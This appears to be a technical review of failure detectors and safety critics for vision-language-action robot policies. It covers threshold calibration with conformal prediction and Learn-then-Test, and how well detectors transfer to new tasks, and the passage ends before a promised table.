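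Discounting can make the critic rate a robot as safe when it is certain to crash. Suppose that the crash is $n$ steps away and that the margin stays at 10 cm until then. The discounted value is $10 - 15\gamma^n$, and a positive value means safe. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value is positive when the crash is eight or more steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is positive at 41 or more steps. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues more generally that some discounted versions alter the original meaning of reachability.

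If the target uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one, $Q$ becomes the worst margin that this policy will reach. The critic then estimates whether the policy will fail, as a failure predictor does, but it outputs a margin instead of a probability.

### Critics that read images

Control engineers can compute a safety margin when they know where everything is, but a critic for a camera-equipped robot has to work from images. Several recent critics use features from DINOv2 or DINOv3, general image encoders that are separate from the robot's policy. *AnySafe* (2025) trained a model to predict how DINOv2 features change with the robot's actions, using 1,300 recorded trajectories, 1,000 of them random movements. It then trained a critic inside that model. In a test, a real Franka arm swept small objects with a brush while avoiding an arrangement that a person specified with a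 picture at run time.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) used DINOv3 features in the same way to correct the actions of a camera-based policy on a real arm. Without the correction, the robot lifted a bag and spilled its contents every time. The critic could evaluate thousands of candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. A survey, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), concludes that such methods help with contacts and forces that are hard to model but lack strict guarantees. Because the encoder is separate from the policy, these critics do not necessarily miss what the policy misses.

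### ShieldVLA

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, built a reachability critic for VLAs, but used it to train the policy, not to monitor it. During training in simulation, the critic estimates the safety value of the policy's action. If the value is above a threshold, training rewards only task progress. If it is below, training ignores the task and shifts the policy towards actions with a higher safety value. The finished policy runs without the critic.

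The margins come from a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. For the navigation tests, it rates each frame on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading for it. Tayal and Nambi add up the ratings with fixed weights, then fit two numbers that convert the sum into a margin. The fitting uses only a label for whether anything unsafe happened in each episode.

The critic consists of an image encoder and a small head that also takes the action as input. The encoder starts from the VLA's own in some tests, and whether it stays frozen also varies:

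| Test | Policy | Critic's image encoder | Encoder weights | Next action in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL, a simple simulated car | small custom network | the policy's own | fine-tuned | the policy's |
| TurtleBot-Nav, a wheeled robot | OmniVLA | EfficientNet-B0, trained on ImageNet photos | frozen | the policy's |
| Safety-CHORES Nav and Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm | a VLA based on SPOC | the VLA's own | frozen | the best of 20 |
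| Franka-Reach, a robot arm | OpenVLA-OFT | the VLA's own | frozen | the policy's |

Tayal and Nambi do not compare a frozen encoder with a fine-tuned one on the same test. Because the robots, tasks and encoders all differ, their results can't show which choice is better, or whether a VLA's encoder is a better basis for a critic than an ordinary one. Even where the critic uses the VLA's encoder, it receives image features that the language model has not yet processed, so it has no information about how the policy relates the image to the instruction.

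The last column also affects how to interpret the critic. The critic estimates whether a safe course of action still exists only in the two Safety-CHORES tests. In the other three, it estimates how close the current policy will come to a violation. Training gradually brings these two estimates closer by moving the policy towards safer actions, but only in states that the critic already rates as unsafe.

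The next table compares ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalises the expected safety cost throughout training. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without any violation. Cost is the total per episode, averaged over 200 episodes.

| Test | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
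| TurtleBot-Nav | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.5 |

The success rate rose by 13 points on average. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but that figure is correct only if the cost on Dubins-VL is zero. Their results give 1.30, which makes the average reduction about 47%. Either way the improvement is large, but the robot still fails or breaks a constraint in about half its attempts, so it is far from safe.

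Part of the gain comes from how training uses the critic. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic on TurtleBot-Nav but turned its value into a penalty that applied everywhere, success fell from 54% to 33% and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.05 on Dubins-VL cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 without reducing success. In theory, zero separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable. But discounting can place that boundary too close to the obstacle, as in the wall example, and so can ordinary errors in a learned critic.

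The VLM's ratings are a weak source of labels. On TurtleBot frames from shortly before contact, they separated dangerous frames from safe ones with a ROC-AUC of 51%, or 61% after a larger VLM had proposed two more questions. On Safety-CHORES Nav, the ROC-AUC was 55%. A critic can average out some of this noise over many frames. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the ratings with a plain signal for collision or no collision, the TurtleBot policy succeeded less often (31%) but had a much lower cost (2.8). The Franka results were similar. In those two tests, using the VLM's ratings instead of the collision signal raised the success rate but did not make the policy safer. The ratings did lower the cost on both Safety-CHORES tasks.

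Tayal and Nambi also changed the colours and lighting of the scenes after training. With both changes at once, ShieldVLA's cost on TurtleBot-Nav rose from 6.9 to 10.7, while SafeVLA's rose from 14.6 to 22.7. On Safety-CHORES Nav, ShieldVLA's cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more cautious when the images look unfamiliar and so steers the policy into recovery sooner, but that can't be the reason, because the critic isn't used after training. The test shows that the trained policy copes well with new colours and lighting, but it doesn't measure whether the critic's values stay accurate. That would require running the critic on the altered images and checking its values against the collisions that followed.

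### Can a frozen VLM see a crash coming?

ShieldVLA fits its VLM ratings to episodes in which something went wrong. A simpler approach uses a frozen VLM's judgement of danger without this fitting. Three 2026 papers by the same two researchers tested this approach on simulated vehicles, and the later two cast doubt on the first.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) proposes using CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to warn of collisions. The method builds on constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping the average safety cost below a budget. A common algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and raises $\lambda$ whenever the cost exceeds the budget. In the paper's simulators, the cost stays at zero until a collision begins, so it gives no direct warning. CLIP provides a danger score by measuring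 how closely each frame matches captions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The average of this score helps to set $\lambda$, and the match with captions about safe driving adds a bonus to the reward.

In a plot of one rollout, the danger score rises several steps before a collision. In an evaluation of 100 episodes on the medium level of the driving simulator MetaDrive, the share of catastrophic episodes, defined as those with a cost of more than four times the budget, fell from 41% to 26%.

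In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) repeated the comparison with more episodes and did not get the same result. The table lists the share of catastrophic episodes in each of the three papers.

| Paper | MetaDrive level | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Medium | 41% | 26% |
| September | Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| September | Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
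| September | Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| October | Hard | 28.1% | 19.2% |

Only the hard level improved, and some of that gain may come from cars that hardly drive. With CLIP, 29% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5% without it. Two sets of training runs with the same settings also differed by seven to eight points. The June paper described its test scenarios as new to the policy, but the September paper found that the simulator maps such scenario numbers back onto the training set.

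The September paper also explains why the danger score could not have given an early warning through $\lambda$. The quantity that drives $\lambda$ is

$$g = (J_C - d) + \eta_2\,(\bar{c} - \tau),$$

where $J_C$ is the average cost, $d$ the budget and $\bar{c}$ the average danger score over a whole round of training. Averaging erases when the score rose. The second term is also tiny. With the settings and scores from a racing simulator, FormulaOne, it comes to 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5), or about 0.001, while the first term is typically around 15. Deleting the second term and replaying the updates changed $\lambda$ by less than 0.0004.

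The score also did not rise before collisions. Tetteh and Fleming tested four versions of it on FormulaOne as predictors of contact within the next 1 to 40 steps. All 96 ROC-AUCs were below 50%, and some were as low as 15%. Counting steps did better, at 51 to 61%. The versions with very low ROC-AUCs could still help predict contact if their sign were reversed, which would turn 15% into 85%.

*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026) examined that drop. The researchers ran CLIP on recordings of policies that had never received its score, so the score could not have influenced the driving. The main score measured confidence by how much better a frame matched the safe captions than the dangerous ones. Across 130 collisions, it began to fall about 20 steps before contact. The drop remained when they compared each frame with others that had the nearest obstacle at the same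 distance and in the same direction.

The drop was largest when obstacles were far away, at 1.4 standard deviations. When they were near it was 0.3, which is within the margin of error. If CLIP were detecting the obstacle, the drop should be largest when the obstacle is near. Most of the captions, safe or dangerous, describe a car on a racetrack. Tetteh and Fleming built a score from only what the captions have in common, with no contrast between safe and dangerous, and it retained 73% of the drop. Negating the safe captions hardly changed the result, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it. The original score therefore mostly measures how much the frame looks like a car on a racetrack. A car that has turned away from the track looks less like that and is also more likely to hit something soon.

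This explanation applies to one small version of CLIP with one list of captions. With a larger version and the same captions, the danger score rose before contact, though nobody has checked whether it responds to the obstacle. The drop also depended on the camera. On FormulaOne it was clear only in the driver's view, and it didn't appear in MetaDrive's view from above. A trained head on frozen features could still work, because it learns from recorded failures which parts of the features matter, whereas CLIP's score here is a fixed comparison with hand-written sentences.

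In the October paper, Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether the improvement on MetaDrive's hard level needs a working danger signal. In these runs, the confidence score only scales the reward bonus. The share of catastrophic episodes was 19.2% with the real score, 17.6% with a constant score of 0.85, and 21.0% with a score copied from a different episode. These differences are within the margin of error, so the confidence score may contribute nothing. However, in the September version of the method, the bonus also includes the frame's match with the safe captions. If the October runs kept that part, the policy still received some information from the images. Copying scores from other episodes would be a good test for ShieldVLA too, because its VLM ratings were barely better than chance on individual frames.

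## Setting the alarm threshold

To use a failure score, someone must decide how high it can go before the robot stops. Few scores have a natural cut-off. A running total depends on how long the task takes, and even ShieldVLA's critic worked better with a threshold of 0.05, although zero should in theory mark the edge of safety. Researchers therefore run the detector on rollouts it did not train on, called the calibration set, and choose a threshold that makes few enough errors there. If they do this carefully, the error rate provably holds for future rollouts, as long as those rollouts resemble the calibration set.

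### Calibrating on successes

The simplest method, split conformal prediction, needs only successful rollouts. Suppose a robot has completed 19 of them and the target is a false alarm in at most 10% of successes. The method takes the highest score from each rollout and sets the threshold at the second-highest of these 19 peaks. If the top three peaks are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the threshold is 0.64.

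If the next successful rollout comes from the same source as the other 19, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The rollout triggers the alarm only if its peak is in the top two, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance. This holds for any score, however bad the detector is.

With $n$ successes and a false-alarm target $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest peak, where

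$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, no finite threshold can meet the target. A 10% target therefore needs at least 9 successes, and a 1% target needs 99. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration on their real robot, too few for any target below about 7%.

The "+1" matters when the set is small. With ten sorted peaks, taking the ninth as the 90% mark will cause false alarms in 2/11, or 18%, of successes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, omits this correction and so describes its error rate as approximate.

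Even with the correction, the 10% is an average over all the calibration sets that one might have collected, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out. A particular set of 19 can be unlucky. The threshold is too low if at most one of the 19 peaks lies in the true top 10%, and the probability of that is

$$0.9^{19} + 19 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{18} \approx 42\%.$$

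So the robot's actual false-alarm rate will be above 10% in about two cases out of five, and above 20% in about one out of twelve. Someone who calibrates once and then deploys the robot may care more about these numbers than about the average.

### A threshold that changes over time

*SAFE*'s MLP outputs a running total, so a constant threshold high enough to avoid false alarms late in a long successful run will be far too high to catch failures near the start. *SAFE* therefore uses functional conformal prediction to set a threshold that varies over time.

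*Foresight* (2026), another failure detector, uses the same kind of band and writes out the steps. First compute the mean score $\mu_t$ of the successful calibration rollouts at each step, and a width $\sigma_t$ that reflects how much they vary there. Then find the largest scaled deviation in each rollout $i$:

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The final step takes the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these deviations, $\hat q$, and sets the threshold at $\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$.

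For example, suppose the scores of successful rollouts average 1.0 at step 10 with a width of 0.2, and 4.0 at step 50 with a width of 0.8. If $\hat q$ is 2, the threshold is 1.4 at step 10 and 5.6 at step 50. A rollout that has reached 2.0 at step 10 triggers the alarm immediately. With a constant threshold of 5.6, it would not trigger the alarm until much later.

Because $R_i$ is a maximum over the whole rollout, a new success is guaranteed to stay below the band at every step with probability $1-\alpha$. Strictly, this guarantee requires separate rollouts for the mean and the quantile, since a mean lies a little closer to the rollouts that produced it than to new ones. Park and colleagues split their calibration set in two for this reason, while *Foresight* uses the same rollouts for both. *Foresight* also picks the $\alpha$ that gives the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation. This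 is a sensible way to tune a detector, but it means $\alpha$ is no longer an error rate the user chose.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A detector that outputs random numbers can be calibrated to raise false alarms in 10% of successes, but it will catch only about 10% of failures. For the same reason, a small $\alpha$ doesn't make an alarm trustworthy. *SAFE* states that a score outside the band indicates failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$". Here $1-\alpha$ is the share of successes that stay below the band, though a reader could easily take it for the probability that the alarm is right.

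The guarantee also doesn't extend to a combination of monitors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* combines STAC, which measures how much successive action plans disagree, with a VLM that checks for lack of progress, but its guarantee covers only STAC. If two monitors each raise false alarms in 10% of successful runs, a robot that stops when either one raises an alarm may stop in up to 20% of them.

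### Bounding missed failures as well

Limiting missed failures requires a calibration set that includes failures. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate VLA-TuG with Learn-then-Test, a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) demonstrated on tasks such as object detection. The method assumes that each candidate threshold is unacceptable unless the data show otherwise.

VLA-TuG has two targets, a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ and an early true-positive rate of at least $\beta$. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, it computes how likely the calibration results would be if the threshold missed one of these targets. It accepts the threshold if those results would be very unlikely.

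With 80 successes in the calibration set, VLA-TuG allows at most six false alarms, an observed rate of 7.5%, to establish that the true rate is below a target of 20%. If the true rate were 20%, six or fewer false alarms would occur with a probability of about 0.2%, which is within VLA-TuG's cut-off of 0.25%, but the probability of seven or fewer would be about 0.5%. The threshold must also pass a similar test on the failed rollouts, which checks the early-detection target.

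The cut-off is strict because any of the 181 thresholds could pass by luck. The procedure starts at 40 points along the list and moves upward from each until a threshold fails, rather than testing every threshold independently. It needs many starting points because the lowest thresholds raise too many false alarms, the highest catch too few failures, and nobody knows in advance where the good ones are. Dividing the overall error allowance of 10% among the 40 starts leaves 0.25% for each.

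In return, the guarantee is stronger than the conformal one. With a probability of at least 90% over the choice of calibration set, every accepted threshold meets both targets:

$$P\big(\mathrm{FPR}(h) \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{early}}(h) \ge \beta \ \text{ for every accepted } h\big) \ge 0.9$$

Because this covers all the accepted thresholds at once, Podolinsky and colleagues can use the one that, in the calibration set, caught the most failures early.

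Sometimes no threshold passes, and the procedure returns none. The detector may separate failures from successes so poorly that every threshold low enough to catch the required share of failures also stops too many successes. There may also be too few rollouts to certify a threshold. With 14 successes, as on the real robot, even a threshold with no false alarms cannot be certified for a target below about 35%. The simulated LIBERO-X runs each had 66 to 90 successes for calibration, and a 10% target there allows at most one false alarm in the whole set.

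### The chance that an alarm is real

The two Learn-then-Test targets together also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real, which a limit on false alarms alone cannot do.

Suppose 30% of rollouts fail, and the detector catches at least 60% of failures early and raises a false alarm in at most 20% of successes. Out of 1,000 rollouts, at least 180 of the 300 failures and at most 140 of the 700 successes trigger an alarm. At least 56% of alarms (180 out of 320) are therefore real.

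In general, let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that fail. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}} \;\ge\; \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

The inequality holds because early alarms are a subset of all alarms, so the ordinary true-positive rate is also at least $\beta$. The fraction is smallest when the true-positive rate is at the lowest value the targets allow and the false-positive rate is at the highest.

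The table shows how the bound changes with the failure rate for the same detector, which catches 60% of failures early with 20% false alarms.

| Rollouts that fail | Alarms that are real, at least |
|---|---|
| 58% | 81% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 3% |

If 5% of rollouts fail, the false-positive rate would have to be about 3% for half the alarms to be real. Certifying that rate with VLA-TuG's procedure would take nearly 190 successful calibration rollouts with no false alarms.

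The first row is for LIBERO-X, where 58% of GR00T's rollouts failed. Podolinsky and colleagues report bounds of 58 to 71% there, at most 13 points above the failure rate. The 58% bound comes from setting the targets for false alarms and early detections both to 15%. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, they cancel out of the formula and the bound is just $\pi$, so a random alarm would do as well. The best pair of targets, 20% false alarms and 35% early detections, gives 71%. For a policy that fails in 5% of rollouts, the same pair would give 8%.

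These are worst cases, and the detector did much better in practice. With the 15% targets, 93% of alarms were real on seen tasks and 86% on unseen ones.

The bound also requires an estimate of $\pi$, which can change with the task. When $\pi$ was estimated by the calibration set's failure rate, the bound held on unseen tasks in 70 to 100% of certified runs. Substituting the unseen tasks' own failure rate raised this share from 80 to 100% at the 40% false-alarm target but lowered it from 70 to 60% at the 50% target. Podolinsky and colleagues write that the substitution removes most of the cases where the bound failed, which is true at the 40% target but not at the 50% target.

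### Why a new task breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that the calibration rollouts and the new rollout are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any outcome. In the example with 19 rollouts, this assumption makes all 20 places in the ranking equally likely.

The steps within a rollout are not exchangeable because their order matters, as when a robot must grasp a cup before lifting it. The guarantee still holds as long as each rollout contributes a single number, such as its highest score, and the rollouts themselves are exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) makes this point for a two-armed robot and adds that the guarantee no longer strictly holds once the surroundings change, the hardware wears or a sensor drifts.

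A new task is a much bigger change. Suppose the 19 successes all come from opening drawers and the robot now has to unfold a cloth. If the head gives slightly higher scores to the features of cloth, successful attempts might all peak at around 0.7, and nearly every one would trigger an alarm at the old threshold of 0.64. The detector could still rank failures above successes perfectly on the new task, because raising all the scores together doesn't change their order.

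Park and colleagues are more optimistic. They calibrate on seen tasks, as *SAFE* does, and argue that exchangeability still holds approximately because successful rollouts have similar score curves on seen and unseen tasks. That can be true for a particular detector and set of tasks, but the only way to check is to run the new tasks.

One remedy is to make the calibration set more like deployment. Rajaprakash and colleagues do this with the same kinds of altered rollouts that they add to the training data. Even without retraining the head, this raised their nine-threshold version of ROC-AUC in all four tests, for example from 26 to 34% with π0 on the real arm. They note that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and a detector may still make mistakes under changes that the calibration set doesn't include.

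### How the targets held up

*SAFE* calibrated its band on seen tasks and checked it on unseen ones. The false-positive rate was close to the target in two of five tests (OpenVLA on LIBERO and π0 on SimplerEnv) and above it in the other three (π0 on LIBERO, π0-FAST on LIBERO, and π0-FAST on the real robot). The results come from a single random split of the tasks. No other detector in the comparison met its targets consistently either.

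New tasks may not be the only cause. *SAFE* calibrated the band on the same rollouts it had used to choose the head's settings. That choice would favor settings that happen to give the successful rollouts in that set low scores, so the threshold would be somewhat too low for other rollouts, including those from seen tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested calibration more thoroughly, with 14 runs on LIBERO-X. They applied three methods to the same VLA-TuG scores: Learn-then-Test, a constant threshold set from the highest score in each successful rollout, and *SAFE*'s band. The last three columns of the table give the share of runs in which the false-positive rate on unseen tasks stayed within the target, counting only certified runs for Learn-then-Test.

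| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Learn-then-Test | Highest score | *SAFE*'s band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

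According to the paper's summary, false alarms stayed within the target on unseen tasks in 40 to 86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% of runs for the older methods. The 21% maximum is correct only for the highest-score method at targets of 15% and above. *SAFE*'s band met the 15% target in 29% of runs. At the 10% target, the older methods stayed within the target in 50% and 36% of runs, while Learn-then-Test certified nothing.

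The older methods' false-positive rates on unseen tasks were well above their targets. With a 20% target, the average rate was 37% for the highest-score method and 31% for the band. With a 50% target, it was about 80% for both.

Comparing the columns directly is unfair, however, because Learn-then-Test returned no threshold for four to seven of the 14 runs at each target from 15% up, and its percentages exclude those runs. In the excluded runs, the detector probably already separated failures poorly on seen tasks. The older methods returned a threshold for every run, including those. A fair comparison would score all three methods only on the runs that Learn-then-Test certified, but Podolinsky and colleagues do not report one.

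In the worst case, where every refusal counts as a miss, Learn-then-Test met its false-alarm target in 29 to 43% of all 14 runs. That still beats both older methods at every target from 15% up, though by a much smaller margin than in the table. This way of counting is harsh, since a refusal at least warns the user before deployment.

The number of refusals also depends on the early-detection targets. For each false-alarm target, Podolinsky and colleagues report the highest early-detection target they could certify in at least half the runs, so the table could never show more than seven refusals for any certified pair of targets. An engineer who needs 80% of failures caught in time cannot keep lowering that target to get enough runs to pass. Even the certified targets were modest, and on unseen tasks the early-detection target held in 57 to 90% of certified runs.

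Much of Learn-then-Test's remaining advantage comes from its safety margin. It has to establish its guarantees from a small sample, so it picks a threshold with far fewer false alarms than the target allows. With a 20% target, its false-alarm rate averaged 10% on seen tasks and 16% on unseen ones, and it caught 37% of failures early on the unseen tasks. The highest-score method with a 10% target performed almost the same over all 14 runs, with false-alarm rates of 9% and 16% and 35% of failures caught early. Someone who expects new tasks could get a similar threshold by setting the simpler method's target to half the false-alarm rate they can tolerate, but they would have no guarantee on missed failures and no warning when the detector isn't good enough.

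On seen tasks, Learn-then-Test met both targets in every certified run, while the highest-score method met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of runs. Podolinsky and colleagues describe this as a false sense of safety, but conformal calibration is only meant to keep the average false-positive rate within the target, and it did. The average was 9.3% for the 10% target, 19.2% for 20% and 28.6% for 30%. When the average is close to the target, many individual runs will be above it, as in the example with 19 rollouts.

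All these shares rest on few independent tests, because the 14 runs cover only ten different sets of unseen tasks. The three runs that withheld individual tasks all used the same set, and the three that withheld combinations of skill and object all used another.

If the robot can practise a new task before deployment, the most direct solution is to calibrate on that task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a threshold for each task from the peak scores in that task's rollouts. The head needs no retraining, and as long as conditions stay the same, new successes are again exchangeable with the calibration set. At the 30 to 60% success rates that *SAFE* cites for new tasks, collecting 19 successes would take roughly 30 to 65 attempts.

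## How well detectors transfer to new tasks

Calibrating on a new task helps only if the detector already gives failed attempts at that task higher scores than successful ones, because no threshold can separate scores that overlap completely. *SAFE* argues that detectors can transfer to new tasks because a policy's features are similar across failing rollouts, whatever the task. Training a head on some tasks and measuring its ROC-AUC on others tests this.

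### Holding out tasks

*SAFE* ran this test in five set-ups. Three used LIBERO-10, with OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 as the policies and three of the ten tasks held out. The fourth used SimplerEnv, with an open-source version of π0 on two simulated robots. The head trained on three of each robot's four tasks. *SAFE* left out the task of picking up a Coke can because the policy succeeded 98% of the time, leaving almost no failures to detect. The fifth set-up was a real Franka arm running π0-FAST, with three of 13 tasks held out and 30 successes and 30 failures per task.

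The table gives the ROC-AUC in per cent, averaged over three random choices of held-out tasks in simulation and five on the real arm.

| Set-up | MLP, seen | MLP, unseen | LSTM, seen | LSTM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 93.0 | 84.5 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 71.1 |
| π0 (open-source version), SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
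| Mean of the four | 81.4 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8 | 64.2 | 77.3 | 58.7 |

In simulation, the MLP's score fell by only 3.4 points on average from seen to unseen tasks, and hardly at all with OpenVLA and π0. It scored 78.0% on unseen tasks, compared with 73.9% for the best nearest-neighbour method, which trains no network. Most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where the MLP was 13.5 points ahead. But each SimplerEnv test covers only one held-out task per robot, and the two methods' scores varied by 8 and 12 points depending on which task was held out. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the nearest-neighbour method was four points ahead of the MLP.

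On the real arm the MLP dropped from 87% to 64%, and no other method did better on the unseen tasks.

When a test covers several tasks at once, a head can also score well by recognising which tasks are hard. Suppose a policy fails 80% of the time at one held-out task and 20% at another. A head that gives every rollout of the harder task the same high score, and every rollout of the easier task the same low score, reaches a ROC-AUC of 80% without detecting any mistakes. This could inflate the LIBERO results. It can't explain the 84.8% on SimplerEnv, where each robot has only one unseen task, or the results on the real arm, where every task has equal numbers of successes and failures.

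The real arm is therefore the cleaner test. The 87% on seen tasks must come from evidence of failure within each task, and most of what the head learned from it did not transfer to other tasks. The MLP's score is a running total, which may exaggerate the drop a little. The real tasks lasted between 200 and 500 steps, so a success at a long task can end with a higher total than a failure at a short one. But the LSTM's score doesn't accumulate, and it did even worse on unseen tasks.

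### New to the head or new to the policy

The held-out tasks in *SAFE*'s LIBERO tests were new only to the head, since the policies had already learned to perform them.

The real-arm tasks were also at least partly new to the policy. This version of π0-FAST was trained on DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations, and *SAFE* added no demonstrations of its 13 tasks. Some of these tasks, such as closing a drawer, probably resemble tasks in DROID, but the policy had not been trained with these objects in this scene.

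Podolinsky and colleagues did fine-tune the policy for their real-robot tests. The table compares the two papers.

| Test | Tasks held out from the head | Had the policy trained on them? |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | yes |
| *SAFE*, SimplerEnv | 1 of 4 per robot | on real recordings of similar tasks |
| *SAFE*, real Franka arm | 3 of 13 | no, only on DROID |
| VLA-TuG, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
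| VLA-TuG, LIBERO-X | 9 to 59 of 218 | not stated |
| VLA-TuG, real Kinova arm | 1 of 8 | yes, 50 to 100 demonstrations of each |

A robot given a task that nobody has demonstrated is in a similar situation to the Franka arm, so its detector's score is likely to be closer to 64% than to 78%.

*SAFE*'s results don't establish that fine-tuning makes the features transfer. The seen tasks on the real arm were as new to the policy as the unseen ones, and the head still reached 87% on them. So the features contain evidence of failure even on unfamiliar tasks, but in a form that differs from task to task. Fine-tuning might make that form more uniform. *SAFE*'s own explanation is that its real tasks were more varied than LIBERO's. Separating the two explanations would require running the same tasks with two versions of a policy, one fine-tuned on the held-out tasks and one not, which neither paper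 did.

### Elapsed time as a giveaway

Full-length LIBERO rollouts also favor a detector that only counts steps, because failures run to the time limit and successes end sooner. Such a detector would look like an ideal task-general one even though it uses no information about the robot. The heads do not receive the time step as input, but an LSTM can count its inputs, and the MLP's running total rises at every step regardless of the features.

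*SAFE*'s correction cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest, so the metric excludes failures that happen after that point. If the fastest success takes 200 steps, for example, the metric excludes a failure in which the robot drops a cup at step 300.

The correction also works only within a task. Suppose the test includes two tasks with 50 rollouts each. The cut for task A is at 100 steps, and 10 of its rollouts fail. The cut for task B is at 200 steps, and 30 of its rollouts fail. The step counter now gives every rollout of A a score of 100 and every rollout of B a score of 200. If the metric pools the two tasks, there are 40 failures and 60 successes to compare. The counter ranks the 30 failures of B above the 40 successes of A, ties within each task, and gets the remaining pairs wrong:

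$$\frac{30 \times 40 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 \times 40 + 30 \times 20)}{40 \times 60} \approx 71\%$$

A detector that uses only elapsed time can therefore still beat chance if longer tasks fail more often, which seems likely. Computing the ROC-AUC separately for each task and averaging the results would fix this.

The SimplerEnv and real-arm rollouts don't have this problem, because *SAFE* ran each one for a fixed time whether or not the robot succeeded. They do have a milder one. By the end of a rollout, a successful robot has nothing left to do and a failed task is visibly unfinished, so a detector that only recognised finished tasks would rank the rollouts well, but too late for the warning to be useful. In *SAFE*'s real-arm examples, the score stops rising once the task is complete.

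Not all later papers have adopted the correction. The main text of *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, by Park and colleagues, doesn't describe such a cut, and it reports higher scores for *SAFE*'s MLP on seen LIBERO-10 tasks than *SAFE* does. With π0, *SAFE* reports a ROC-AUC of 73.5%, while Park and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 87.0%. With OpenVLA, the figures are 72.7% and 82.3%. Balanced accuracy at one threshold is usually no higher than ROC-AUC, so the scores from Park and colleagues would normally be the lower ones. Full-length rollouts would explain the gap, since they let the detector use elapsed time as a cue. They also give it more of each failure to detect, which is a legitimate advantage. The two papers also used different rollouts and read different layers, so the published numbers can't show how much of the gap is due to elapsed time.

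Podolinsky and colleagues do not describe a cut either, but their early-detection area gives no credit for late alarms, so a detector gains little by counting steps. In a hypothetical example, five successes last 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 seconds, and four failures run to a 26-second limit, with onsets at 4, 7, 9 and 14 seconds. A step counter that raises the alarm just after 12 seconds catches every failure without a false alarm, so its ordinary ROC-AUC is 100%. Only one of those alarms comes before the onset, and the early-detection area is 25%, close to the 20% that random alarms can reach. The exceptions are failures in which the robot is merely too slow, because their onset is the end of the rollout. These make up less than 3% of the failures in each of the four data sets.

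### From new tasks to new skills

*SAFE* picked its held-out tasks at random. For VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues tried to control how different the held-out tasks were. Each of their 218 LIBERO-X tasks has a skill, such as stacking objects or pushing a button, and a signature, which combines the skill with the kind of object, the spatial relation, the landmark and the length of the task. They split the tasks in three ways:

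- The new-task split withholds 43 individual tasks. Other tasks with the same skill and signature can remain in training.
- The new-combination split withholds all 56 tasks with certain signatures. The head has trained on the parts but not on this combination of them.
- The new-skill split withholds every task that uses one skill. They repeated this for each of eight skills.

The table gives the early-detection area in per cent, for seen tasks before the slash and unseen tasks after it.

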